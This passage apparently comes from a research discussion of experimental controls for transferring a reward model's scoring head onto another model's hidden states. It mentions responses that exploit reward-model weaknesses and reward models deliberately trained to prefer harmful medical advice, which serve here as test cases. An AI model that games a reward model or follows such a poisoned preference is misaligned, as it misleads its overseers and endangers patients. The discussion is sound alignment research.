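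Success may come entirely from B's base model rather than its training on preferences. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning about 80% of the time using the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. If A's head works equally well on B's base model, B does contain the information, but probably already did before it was trained as a reward model.

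Random maps provide another control. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) replaced many of a Gemma model's input token vectors with vectors mapped from other models. Performance fell to chance when the map was random or missing, so the fitted map was essential. A reward head moved with a random rotation should also perform at chance, and if it doesn't, the test texts are probably too easy.

A moved head that reproduces A's rewards also reproduces A's mistakes. *HARVE* (2026) collects pairs in which a reward model scores a response that exploits its weaknesses above a better one, and finds the average direction between their hidden states. It then edits the reward head to be less sensitive to that direction. If A's head responds to such a direction, it may do so on B's states as well. The moved head's agreement with A can then come from a shared weakness, so the test should include honesty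 pairs that A gets wrong.

Some reward models have no single head to transfer. With ArmoRM, a researcher would have to transfer the directions for all 19 objectives separately and apply the weights ArmoRM assigns to them for each prompt. Averaging the directions would test a reward that ArmoRM never gives.

The reward models that Puri and Prakash trained to prefer harmful medical advice would make a good first trial because the right answer is known. The Llama-based copy usually scored the harmful answer higher, so its final hidden states must distinguish harmful from sound advice. Applying the original model's head to those states should therefore restore the preference for sound advice, but it might not if the map between the two models' states is fitted on ordinary responses. The copy still ranked most of those responses correctly, so the map would match high-reward states in the copy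 to high-reward states in the original. It could then carry over the preference for harmful advice, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the copy had lost the information.
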